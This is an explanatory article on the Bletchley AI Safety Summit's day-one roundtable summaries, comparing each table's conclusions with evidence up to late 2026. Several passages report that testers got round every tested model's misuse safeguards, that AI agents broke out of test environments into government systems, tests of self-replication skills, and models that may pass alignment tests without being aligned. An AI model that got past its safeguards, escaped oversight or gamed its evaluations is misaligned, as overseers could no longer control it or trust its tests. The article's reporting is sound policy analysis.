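# The Roundtable Chairs' Summaries from Day One of the Bletchley AI Safety Summit, 1 November 2023

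## What are the chairs' summaries, and how were they produced?

The Roundtable Chairs' Summaries are a short paper of bullet points from the first day of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park. On that day, 1 November 2023, ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society met at eight closed roundtables. Four covered the risks of the most advanced AI systems, and four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The paper has one entry for each roundtable, with a title, a sentence or so on the subject, the chair's name and a handful of points from the discussion. The UK government published it the same day under the full title *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023).

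### The summit and its subject

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November and drew about 150 representatives, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). China took part, which had not been certain beforehand. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, called the invitation "a very big call" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, and argued that no set of AI rules could properly be called global without China's signature. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent.

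The subject was "frontier AI". The UK government's briefing for the event, *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition has no fixed threshold, for computing power or anything else, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. In November 2023 the frontier meant OpenAI's GPT-4 and its equivalents, and the chairs' statements about "current" models refer to systems of that generation.

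Officials also narrowed the agenda to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or cyberattacks. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. They considered misinformation, bias and mass automation better left to national processes and existing international ones, though one of the eight roundtables covered AI's wider effects on society.

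### What the paper's status is

In a short preamble, the UK government describes the contents as points "discussed with the Chairs of each roundtable", which summarise "key discussion points, themes and emerging issues". It says it is publishing them "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document". This disclaimer is useful because the government's website labels the document a "Policy paper", and readers could easily mistake its contents for the position of Rishi Sunak's government. The paper is unsigned, does not bind anyone, including the chairs, and does not attribute points to individual speakers. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, described the summaries as high-level principles rather than specific safety measures.

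Several documents came out of the summit within three days, and their titles are easy to mix up. The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is a joint statement by 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop risk-based policies in their own countries. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The Summit Chair's Summary of 2 November is the UK's account of the whole meeting, with some of the UK's own priorities added. A further set of roundtable summaries, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 2 November* (2023), came out on 3 November and covers three sessions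 from the second day, all chaired by UK ministers.

The UK government misplaced the apostrophe on its landing page for the day-one paper, writing "Chair's" although there were eight chairs. This makes the title look even more like the Summit Chair's Summary, a separate text by a different author.

### How the day ran

On 16 October, the UK government released its *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), which listed two blocks of four roundtables, "Understanding Frontier AI Risks" and "Improving Frontier AI Safety". The government promised to publish conclusions from each session at the end of the summit. It published the summaries a day early and described them more modestly, as themes and emerging issues.

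Most of the differences between the October descriptions of the eight topics and the published ones are trivial, such as the addition of the word "capability" to the title of the roundtable on developers. A more significant change is in the description of roundtable 4, on the integration of frontier AI into society. The October version listed election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequalities; the published version lists all of these except bias. The paper contains no explanation for the omission, which may be only an editor's tidying, and the same entry later mentions using AI to address societal bias. But the omission was awkward because the government had said that bias was among the topics that belonged in other forums, and trade unions and civil society groups were already complaining that the summit put speculative future risks ahead of existing harms.

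Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired roundtable 4, recalled in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* that guests went through security between seven and eight in the morning, then had coffee until the programme started at half past ten. Representatives of the United States, China, India and Nigeria, among others, spoke at the opening plenary. There, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Sunak had announced a British one the week before. The British institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*.

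The delegates then split up for the four roundtables on risk, which researchers from the Frontier AI Taskforce opened with demonstrations. The Taskforce, then eighteen weeks old, was a research team inside the UK government whose job was to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. Two days before the summit, its chair had announced that the team would show the first results of its research on day one (Hogarth, 2023). The team planned ten-minute presentations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), which were also the topics of the four roundtables.

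The host therefore presented its own evidence to the delegates before their discussions began. The Taskforce hoped that the demonstrations would raise awareness of frontier risks and of the need for coordinated action before developers released more capable systems. A week later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government credited the demonstrations and a discussion paper it had published beforehand with informing attendees about the "impact and urgency" of the key risks. Briefing the delegates was not improper, but where the summaries record agreement that a risk is urgent, the demonstrations may have influenced the participants.

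Each roundtable had 35 delegates and seemed well chaired, according to Helen Margetts, a political scientist at the Oxford Internet Institute who took part on the first day (*Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Four tables of 35 make 140 seats, close to the entire attendance, so the four tables in each block almost certainly met at the same time. If so, nobody can have sat through more than two of the eight discussions, and no participant could have vouched for the whole paper from first-hand experience. One chair's plans fit this schedule. Before the summit, The Logic's *Canada looks to make mark at U.K. AI Safety Summit* reported that François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian minister, would chair the misuse table and then join the one on national policymakers.

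Journalists could not check it either, because the organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported. The chairs gave their accounts on a livestream at the end of the day, after the second block of roundtables. The written summaries went online the same day.

### Who wrote the points

"Discussed with the Chairs" leaves open who wrote the summaries, and no drafter is identified there or in the later Summit Chair's Summary. The latter described the key themes of day one as "collated", meaning put together from material that somebody else supplied. A footnote in the UK government's PDF of that document gives the address of the chairs' summaries as the place to find those themes.

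There are some clues to how the summaries were produced. Rebecca Finlay, who chaired the table on national policymakers, wrote in Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* that she had set out "6 critical takeaways and actions" from it, and the paper has six points under that table. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the table on the scientific community. In livestream remarks reported by Computer Weekly, she discussed epistemic modesty, the burden of proof, a list of open research questions and inclusion. The published points cover the same topics in the same order. The style also varies from table to table. The entry for roundtable 8 reads like notes for a talk ("Current models are not the answer. We need better ones."), while the one for roundtable 6 reads like an official communiqué.

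Most likely, the chairs prepared notes for the closing session, with or without help from officials, and officials then assembled the eight sets with a fairly light edit. This is an inference from three or four details and could be wrong for some of the tables. It seems safe to say that nobody had long to argue over wording. The programme began at half past ten and had to fit in a plenary, two rounds of roundtables, a panel discussion on AI in education and the closing remarks, which left a few hours at most to agree a text with eight people.

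### The eight tables and their chairs

| No. | Subject | Chair | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risks to global safety from misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne | Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, Canada |
| 2 | Risks from unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng | Director, International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
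| 3 | Risks from loss of control | Josephine Teo | Minister for Communications and Information, Singapore |
| 4 | Risks from the integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake | International policy director, Stanford Cyber Policy Center |
| 5 | What developers should do to scale capability responsibly | Michelle Donelan | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK |
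| 6 | What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay | Chief executive, Partnership on AI |
| 7 | What the international community should do | Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| 8 | What the scientific community should do | Dame Angela McLean | Government Chief Scientific Adviser, UK |

For the four chairs from outside government, the paper gives only the name of an institution, and two of those names are wrong. "Partnership of AI" should be Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 100 partner organisations, of which Finlay is chief executive according to Responsible AI UK's *Rebecca Finlay*. "Stanford Cyber Policy Institute" should be the Cyber Policy Center at Stanford University, as in Brookings' *Marietje Schaake*. Yi Zeng's post comes from the participants' page of *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series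 of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The paper calls Champagne Minister "for" Innovation, Science and Industry, but his title was Minister "of", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023). The Stanford error was already in the guest list of 31 October, but that list had the Partnership's name right. There is also a stray hyphen in the middle of the last point under roundtable 1, where two points seem to have run together. None of these errors changes the meaning, and they are consistent with a text written and published in one afternoon.

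Four of the chairs were ministers or government officials and four came from research or civil society, with two from each group in each block. A minister chaired the roundtable on what developers should do. No company supplied a chair, although the guest list had about forty names from industry and related organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The chairs were less clearly divided between government and non-government than an even split suggests. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution. Cuéllar (2023) acknowledged in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that Carnegie staff had worked with the UK behind the scenes on parts of the summit and had argued for an international commitment to test models before release. Donelan and McLean, both from the host government, chaired two of the four roundtables on what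 to do, while the chairs of the four roundtables on risk all came from outside it.

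## What did the four roundtables on risk conclude?

The participants at the four roundtables on risk were judging GPT-4 and its rivals, and three years later much of what they concluded can be checked. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) pools the British institute's tests of more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. The report is a year old and models have kept improving, so its figures are closer to a minimum than to a current estimate.

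### Roundtable 1: misuse

François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian innovation minister, chaired this roundtable. Its main finding, in the text the UK government published, was that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The participants expected the risk to grow, because models would very likely become more capable and accurate, and more bad actors would have access to them. Companies had started to add safeguards, but governments needed to act too, especially on testing. Experts were only beginning to understand how the models work, and therefore how to protect them. The participants wanted urgent research into how to stop models from helping attackers, and "global and decisive action now".

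"Slightly easier" is a weak basis for decisive global action, so the argument depends heavily on the forecast. Who attended may partly explain the urgency. In Hemmadi (2023), *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute, touts country's role on 'transformative technology'*, Champagne described sitting next to the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the chief executive of RAND, an American research organisation. RAND was then studying whether language models help people trying to make biological weapons more than an ordinary internet search does, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also noticed that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only non-state attackers, while many specialists in Washington were worried about China, which had a delegation at the summit.

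The roundtable's word "slightly" is now out of date. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By the third quarter of 2025 they completed half, and that year one model completed a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. In biology and chemistry, models outscored people with PhDs on open-ended questions and on advice about failed experiments. The most relevant result is about non-experts, because the roundtable's claim concerned less skilled people. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as those with only the internet. These results come from controlled tests and may not carry over to real attacks, and in late 2025 models still struggled with multi-stage simulated cyberattacks.

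The participants were also right that company safeguards would not be enough. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to get round one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. That is real progress, but they got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A model's resistance depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into defences, and hardly at all on its capability. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

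### Roundtable 2: unpredictable advances

The participants at the second table, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said frontier systems could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier. They thought further surprises were very likely as investment grew, including abilities that developers had neither predicted nor intended. Models would also connect to other systems, and the many possible combinations made the consequences hard to predict before release. The participants expected large benefits in health, education, science and environmental work, but thought the properties behind these benefits also created the risks. They wanted rigorous tests in secure conditions and thought the promised benefits were no reason to "skip or rush" them. They supported sharing evaluation tools, but said people still had to keep watching for new risks.

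Progress since then has been fast, but steadier than the word "leaps" in the roundtable's description suggests. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, has doubled roughly every eight months. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release and found results consistent with an advance roughly on trend.

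It is much harder to establish what a particular model can do. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit. For its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had extensive non-public data but could still only call it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automating research. Anthropic is also not certain that progress will stay smooth, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

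The point about connected tools has also held up. Developers now use "scaffolds", software that lets models use tools and break a job into steps. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a standard software-engineering test by almost 40%, though the AI Security Institute has since seen signs that the gap is closing. Testing a model only without a scaffold before release would have missed much of what it could do afterwards.

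Participants in Zeng's roundtable also discussed open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They acknowledged that such models bring transparency and help researchers. But nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities once a developer has released it. They were particularly concerned about misuse and asked for "an open discussion" of the risks and benefits.

Two other tables also discussed open models briefly. Participants at the seventh, on the international community, said that open models can spread quickly and expected many more countries to host frontier systems within a few years. Participants at the eighth, on science, wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and thought model size mattered. Open-source models were also a listed topic for the sixth table, on national policymakers, but do not appear in its published points.

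"Not too heatedly" suggests that the subject divided people, and other accounts confirm it. Supporters of restricted release argued that advanced models were too dangerous to distribute freely, according to TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). Their opponents feared a monopoly of profit-driven companies and thought that open models would speed up safety research. Jess Whittlestone, a delegate who ran AI policy work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told TIME that the summit had not left enough room to settle the details. In Whittlestone's discussions there was "quite a bit of agreement" on getting beyond a choice between open and closed models, but not on what to do instead.

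Cuéllar, who chaired the seventh table, remembered a more lopsided argument, in which most of the AI safety community saw serious risks in completely open models while "a few puritans steadfastly preached open-source orthodoxy". The wording shows which side Cuéllar found more persuasive, although Cuéllar grants in the same article that accessible models could keep economic power from concentrating in a handful of companies. CSIS also found general scepticism, almost all of it about Llama 2, the open model that Meta had released that summer. Whittlestone's version is probably the better guide to what delegates agreed on, since the published point is only a call for discussion.

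It is still true that nobody can recall an open model, and this matters more now. Over two years, open models narrowed their gap with the best closed ones to between four and eight months in late 2025, according to figures the AI Security Institute collated. They are also harder to protect. The institute's experts broke the safeguards of an open model in about 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one, and a developer cannot repair a model running on somebody else's computer. Early evidence suggests that leaving harmful material out of the training data helps, but researchers do not yet know how well.

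The institute calls the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply an "adaptation buffer". If open models gain the capability within four to eight months, the buffer may be no longer than that. The science roundtable's emphasis on model size looks less useful today, because the cost of building a model with a given level of ability has fallen quickly, and a size limit would let through increasingly capable models.

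### Roundtable 3: loss of control

Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable with the most far-reaching proposal in the UK government's paper.

1. Current systems are "relatively easily controlled". They need a human to prompt them, they generally fail at planning over time towards a goal, and they can do little in the real world.
2. Future models will probably improve in all these respects. Even a system that seems highly intelligent may not decide as a person would, and without adequate supervision it might consider actions that its developers neither expected nor wanted.
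3. Current models are not an existential risk, and it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evades human control. But there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems, if they are misaligned (their behaviour departs from what people intend), misused or inadequately controlled.
4. It may therefore be suitable to take stronger action soon, including "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in, some aspects" of the work on frontier AI. People could enjoy the benefits of existing systems while researchers learned more about safety.
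5. Whether this would work depends on compliance, and on governments being able to stop bad actors from getting round the rules.

The participants also recommended some immediate steps: not letting AI make certain decisions, avoiding relying on it too much, testing models in secure environments and studying how humans could lose control of AI.

The inference from the third step to the fourth is contentious. The participants gave no probability for the threat, and a sceptic can object that there are many disasters nobody can rule out. The usual answer is that an irreversible loss justifies precautions even when its probability is unknown. That answer is more convincing if the reassurance in the first step is becoming less valid, so the three premises behind that reassurance are worth checking against the AI agents of 2026, which carry out tasks with many steps on a user's behalf.

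The need for prompting no longer limits models much. A person still usually starts an agent, but one instruction can now set off a long piece of work. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers "cannot yet guarantee" that agents will always behave as intended. One of the recent incidents happened during the institute's own testing.

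Models have also become much better at planning. In the AI Security Institute's tests on software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded at under 5% in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. Mythos 5 went well beyond that in June 2026, but METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it choose poor measures of success to pursue. So the premise is false for work lasting hours, but it was still partly true this summer for projects of several weeks.

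The third premise, that models could do little in the world, has held up least well. Developers have published over a thousand connections between AI systems and financial tools, and by mid-2025 a growing share of the new ones let the AI make trades or transfer assets rather than just read data. Agents have also caused trouble outside the companies that developed them. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents in September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave evidence on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

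More capable agents are not necessarily out of control. The AI Security Institute tests for skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. Models' success rate on simplified tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in mid-2025. They did worst at installing a copy on new machines. At that time, the institute had no evidence that models had tried to copy themselves, or to underperform deliberately in tests, without being told to.

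In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and Anthropic had a right to veto it, though they changed none of their conclusions in the process. Teo's roundtable had the same reason for reassurance in 2023, that models were not yet capable enough to be dangerous, but this reason gets weaker with every generation of models.

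Researchers still cannot rule out an existential threat. As Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, they have no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies' alignment tests may show only that models have learned to pass them.

An open letter in March 2023 had already called for a six-month pause in the training of large models, and many people in industry had dismissed it as unenforceable. Protesters from Pause AI demanded a pause outside the gates of Bletchley Park, and TIME asked about one inside. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, told reporters that there was no evidence of significant catastrophic harm from models of GPT-4's size and disagreed with calls to pause the next generation. But he expected the industry to have to consider a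 pause "very seriously" within the next five years or so. Cuéllar heard a similar timetable from a well-regarded private-sector delegate, who thought that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 might show rogue behaviour that people would struggle to control.

Teo has not taken the idea further in public. In her May 2026 speech, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), she spoke of studies suggesting "adversarial behaviour by AI Agents" that seek to spread at the expense of safety, and asked researchers to make AI easier to test, monitor and control. She did not call for a pause or limits on development, and presented safety as part of Singapore's appeal to investors rather than "a brake on innovation".

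The developers have come closer to the proposal. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by September 2026 that they had slowed some of their training after a series of incidents. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage of the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

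This is a pause in "some aspects" of frontier development, almost exactly as Teo's table put it, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping or pausing AI development in general is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. Amodei wants the industry to slow down instead. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the proposed legislation would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would amount to a conditional pause for the company concerned.

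Compliance is still the weak point. Anthropic's delay is voluntary and binds nobody else, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay also came after an outside group found, earlier in November, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

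### Roundtable 4: integration into society

The fourth roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, first concluded that the risks of known frontier AI were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", citing economic opportunities, healthcare and development as examples.

Taken literally, this contradicts the third table's conclusion that current models "do not present an existential risk", but the two groups used "existential" differently. Teo's table meant a threat to humanity's survival from systems that did not exist yet, and said only that nobody could rule it out. Schaake's table meant that systems already in use could destroy democratic institutions and people's rights, and stated this as a fact. US Vice President Kamala Harris used the word similarly in a speech in London that day. In a passage quoted by CSIS,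 she asked, if a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, "is that not existential for him?" Calling present harms existential was a way to claim the same urgency for them, after complaints that the summit neglected them.

The participants said governments should make better use of the tools they already had and clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI. Companies and regulators could borrow proven methods from "trust and safety", the work online platforms do to protect their users. Evaluations should cover effects on society, take account of where people use a model, and run continuously on whole workflows instead of fixed sets of questions. The participants also wanted investment in basic research, including in governments' own systems, and saw public procurement as a way to put good evaluation into practice. They wanted citizens,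 including young people, to have a say in how AI is used, for example through seats on government advisory boards. They also did not want to miss the chance to use AI to tackle climate change, reduce societal bias and strengthen democracy.

Jobs are missing from this list. Schaake said afterwards that the subject barely came up at the summit. She was more worried about disinformation, discrimination and the power of companies that disclose so little.

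The evidence since then on democracy is mixed and does not support so strong a claim. The AI Security Institute estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a controlled experiment, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot ended up as well informed as people who searched the internet, though other studies have found that AI can increase belief in false information. The institute also found that larger models are more persuasive, and that training a model to persuade has an even larger effect and tends to make its claims less accurate. Small open models with this training can be about as persuasive as much larger ones, so a campaign would not need a frontier system.

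None of this covers rights, healthcare or economic opportunity, which made up most of the roundtable's claim. The institute deliberately leaves out diffuse economic effects and studies the effects closest to what models can do. But its methods have moved in the direction Schaake's roundtable wanted. It now uses randomised trials on members of the public and simulated working environments alongside the older question sets.

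## What did the four roundtables on action conclude?

Most of the recommendations from the second block of roundtables were specific enough that readers can check whether they were carried out. Companies and governments acted on several of them within a year, nearly always voluntarily. As of late 2026, the British arrangements are still mostly voluntary.

### Roundtable 5: what developers should do

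Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired the roundtable on developers. The participants disagreed about how far companies should increase their models' capabilities and whether anyone could prevent it, but agreed on the need to prepare for the risks. According to the UK government's summary, they thought companies had made significant progress on safety policies but wanted better ones "in months, not years". They called company policies "just the baseline" and said these did not replace government standards and regulation. They also wanted standard benchmarks from trusted outsiders, stronger cybersecurity, and more help from developers with safety research, including data on how people use their systems.

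The policies they had in mind follow an approach called responsible capability scaling, which the UK government had described five days earlier in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). A developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, works out which observations would show that a model has reached that limit, and commits to specific safeguards at that point. If the safeguards are not ready, it pauses development or release.

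Officials gave the example of a developer that aims not to release a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. To apply this aim, the developer needs a test precise enough for different people with the same information to agree on the result, such as a success rate on a set of hacking tasks. It might then set a maximum rate and promise not to release any model that exceeds it until the developer can detect and block attempted attacks. Officials also suggested setting a lower threshold as an early trigger, in case a model improved faster than expected. They admitted that predefined tests were unlikely to catch every risk reliably. A company may also set the threshold, run the test and judge the result itself, which helps explain why the participants wanted outside benchmarks.

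The next day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies backed a plan for outside testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Singapore, recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in public testing teams and share results where this was safe. The companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's account of the whole summit. Neither China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration a day earlier, nor any Chinese company was part of the plan. *Safety Testing* was not binding, and many of its undertakings included qualifiers such as "where possible" and "as appropriate".

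By May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a frontier model before its release, and in the institute's fourth progress report its chair described "real engagement" from the leading companies. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). But this followed several weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, so after three years the institute still could not count on early access.

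Company policies also developed quickly, at least on paper. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, less than seven months after Bletchley, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) counts the commitments among the summits' early achievements, though its assessment is not entirely independent, since co-author Yi Zeng chaired the second roundtable.

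The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but by then the hosts had lost interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, recalled in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had to arrange their own presentations of company frameworks in hotels around the city.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited this decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The change greatly weakened responsible capability scaling, because a threshold constrains a company only if crossing it has a consequence.

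The roundtable was therefore right to call company policies a baseline, but the UK has added little to them. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and the lack of any duty to report incidents. The MPs also wanted better controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, and noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

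### Roundtable 6: what national policymakers should do

Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI chaired this roundtable. Participants wanted governments to address existing and emerging risks in proportion to their seriousness, and argued that regulation and innovation had to "go hand in hand". They said regulation could even encourage innovation, for example through product safety laws and "sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. They also said governments needed to understand AI better, help one another build expertise through shared resources and compatible standards, and close the digital divide through education and training.

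The UK government had given the participants a more specific brief than these points suggest, listing monitoring, accountability mechanisms and licensing as topics. Licensing would require companies to get official permission to develop or release certain systems. None of the six points endorses or rejects it, and Finlay's account in the Partnership on AI blog does not mention it. Finlay remembered a "clear recognition" that governments should avoid "binary choices" between regulation and innovation, and between current and future harms. Finlay thought governments had many ways to protect citizens, "including laws", and wanted companies to meet obligations on safe releases and external oversight.

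In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Ana Valdivia, who teaches AI and policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, said the eight summaries strongly highlighted the need for AI regulation in the UK. That is a fair reading of the fifth and sixth roundtables together, but neither specified what a law should require.

The UK has still not passed a law on frontier AI. Rishi Sunak's government chose not to, and in May 2024 the chair of its institute warned that premature or overly broad rules could damage innovation. The Labour government elected that July has banned some harmful uses, such as making intimate images of people without their consent. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". But according to Breese's *UK wants to lead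 the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The closest thing to a frontier AI law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords that October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause in the same bill would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would add to a cybersecurity law rather than create a general framework for advanced AI.

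On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026), he feared that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. This trade-off between regulation and access is close to the binary choice that Finlay's table had wanted to avoid.

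The worry has some basis, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and the institute cannot test what they withhold. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee of MPs, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union has done something similar with its AI Act, in force since August 2024, which places duties on developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models there, wherever they are based. But the EU has a much larger market to bargain with, so its example does not show whether Britain could do the same.

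Participants in Finlay's roundtable were unsure what the new AI safety institutes would do. The British and American governments had both just announced one, which CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counted among the summit's major tangible outcomes. Britain's technology department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now has over 100 specialists. It publishes test results and gives away its testing software, Inspect, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a model's release. In February 2025, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and strengthened its focus on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

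The American institute changed more. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names within twenty months of the summit.

### Roundtable 7: what the international community should do

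Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment chaired the only table to set itself a deadline. The participants thought countries needed to work together even where their political systems differed, and that the summit showed the world was "already choosing this path". They named three priorities for the next 12 months, that is, up to November 2024:

1. a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and of its risks to global safety and human wellbeing;
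2. a coordinated approach to safety research and to evaluating models;
3. partnerships to share the benefits of AI in ways that narrow global inequalities.

Governments did best on the first. On 2 November the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent scientific report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). This became the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review inspired by the UN's climate reports. The interim edition came out in May 2024, well before the deadline, with input from representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. It covered the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them, and pointed out where scientists disagreed. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and a second in 2026.

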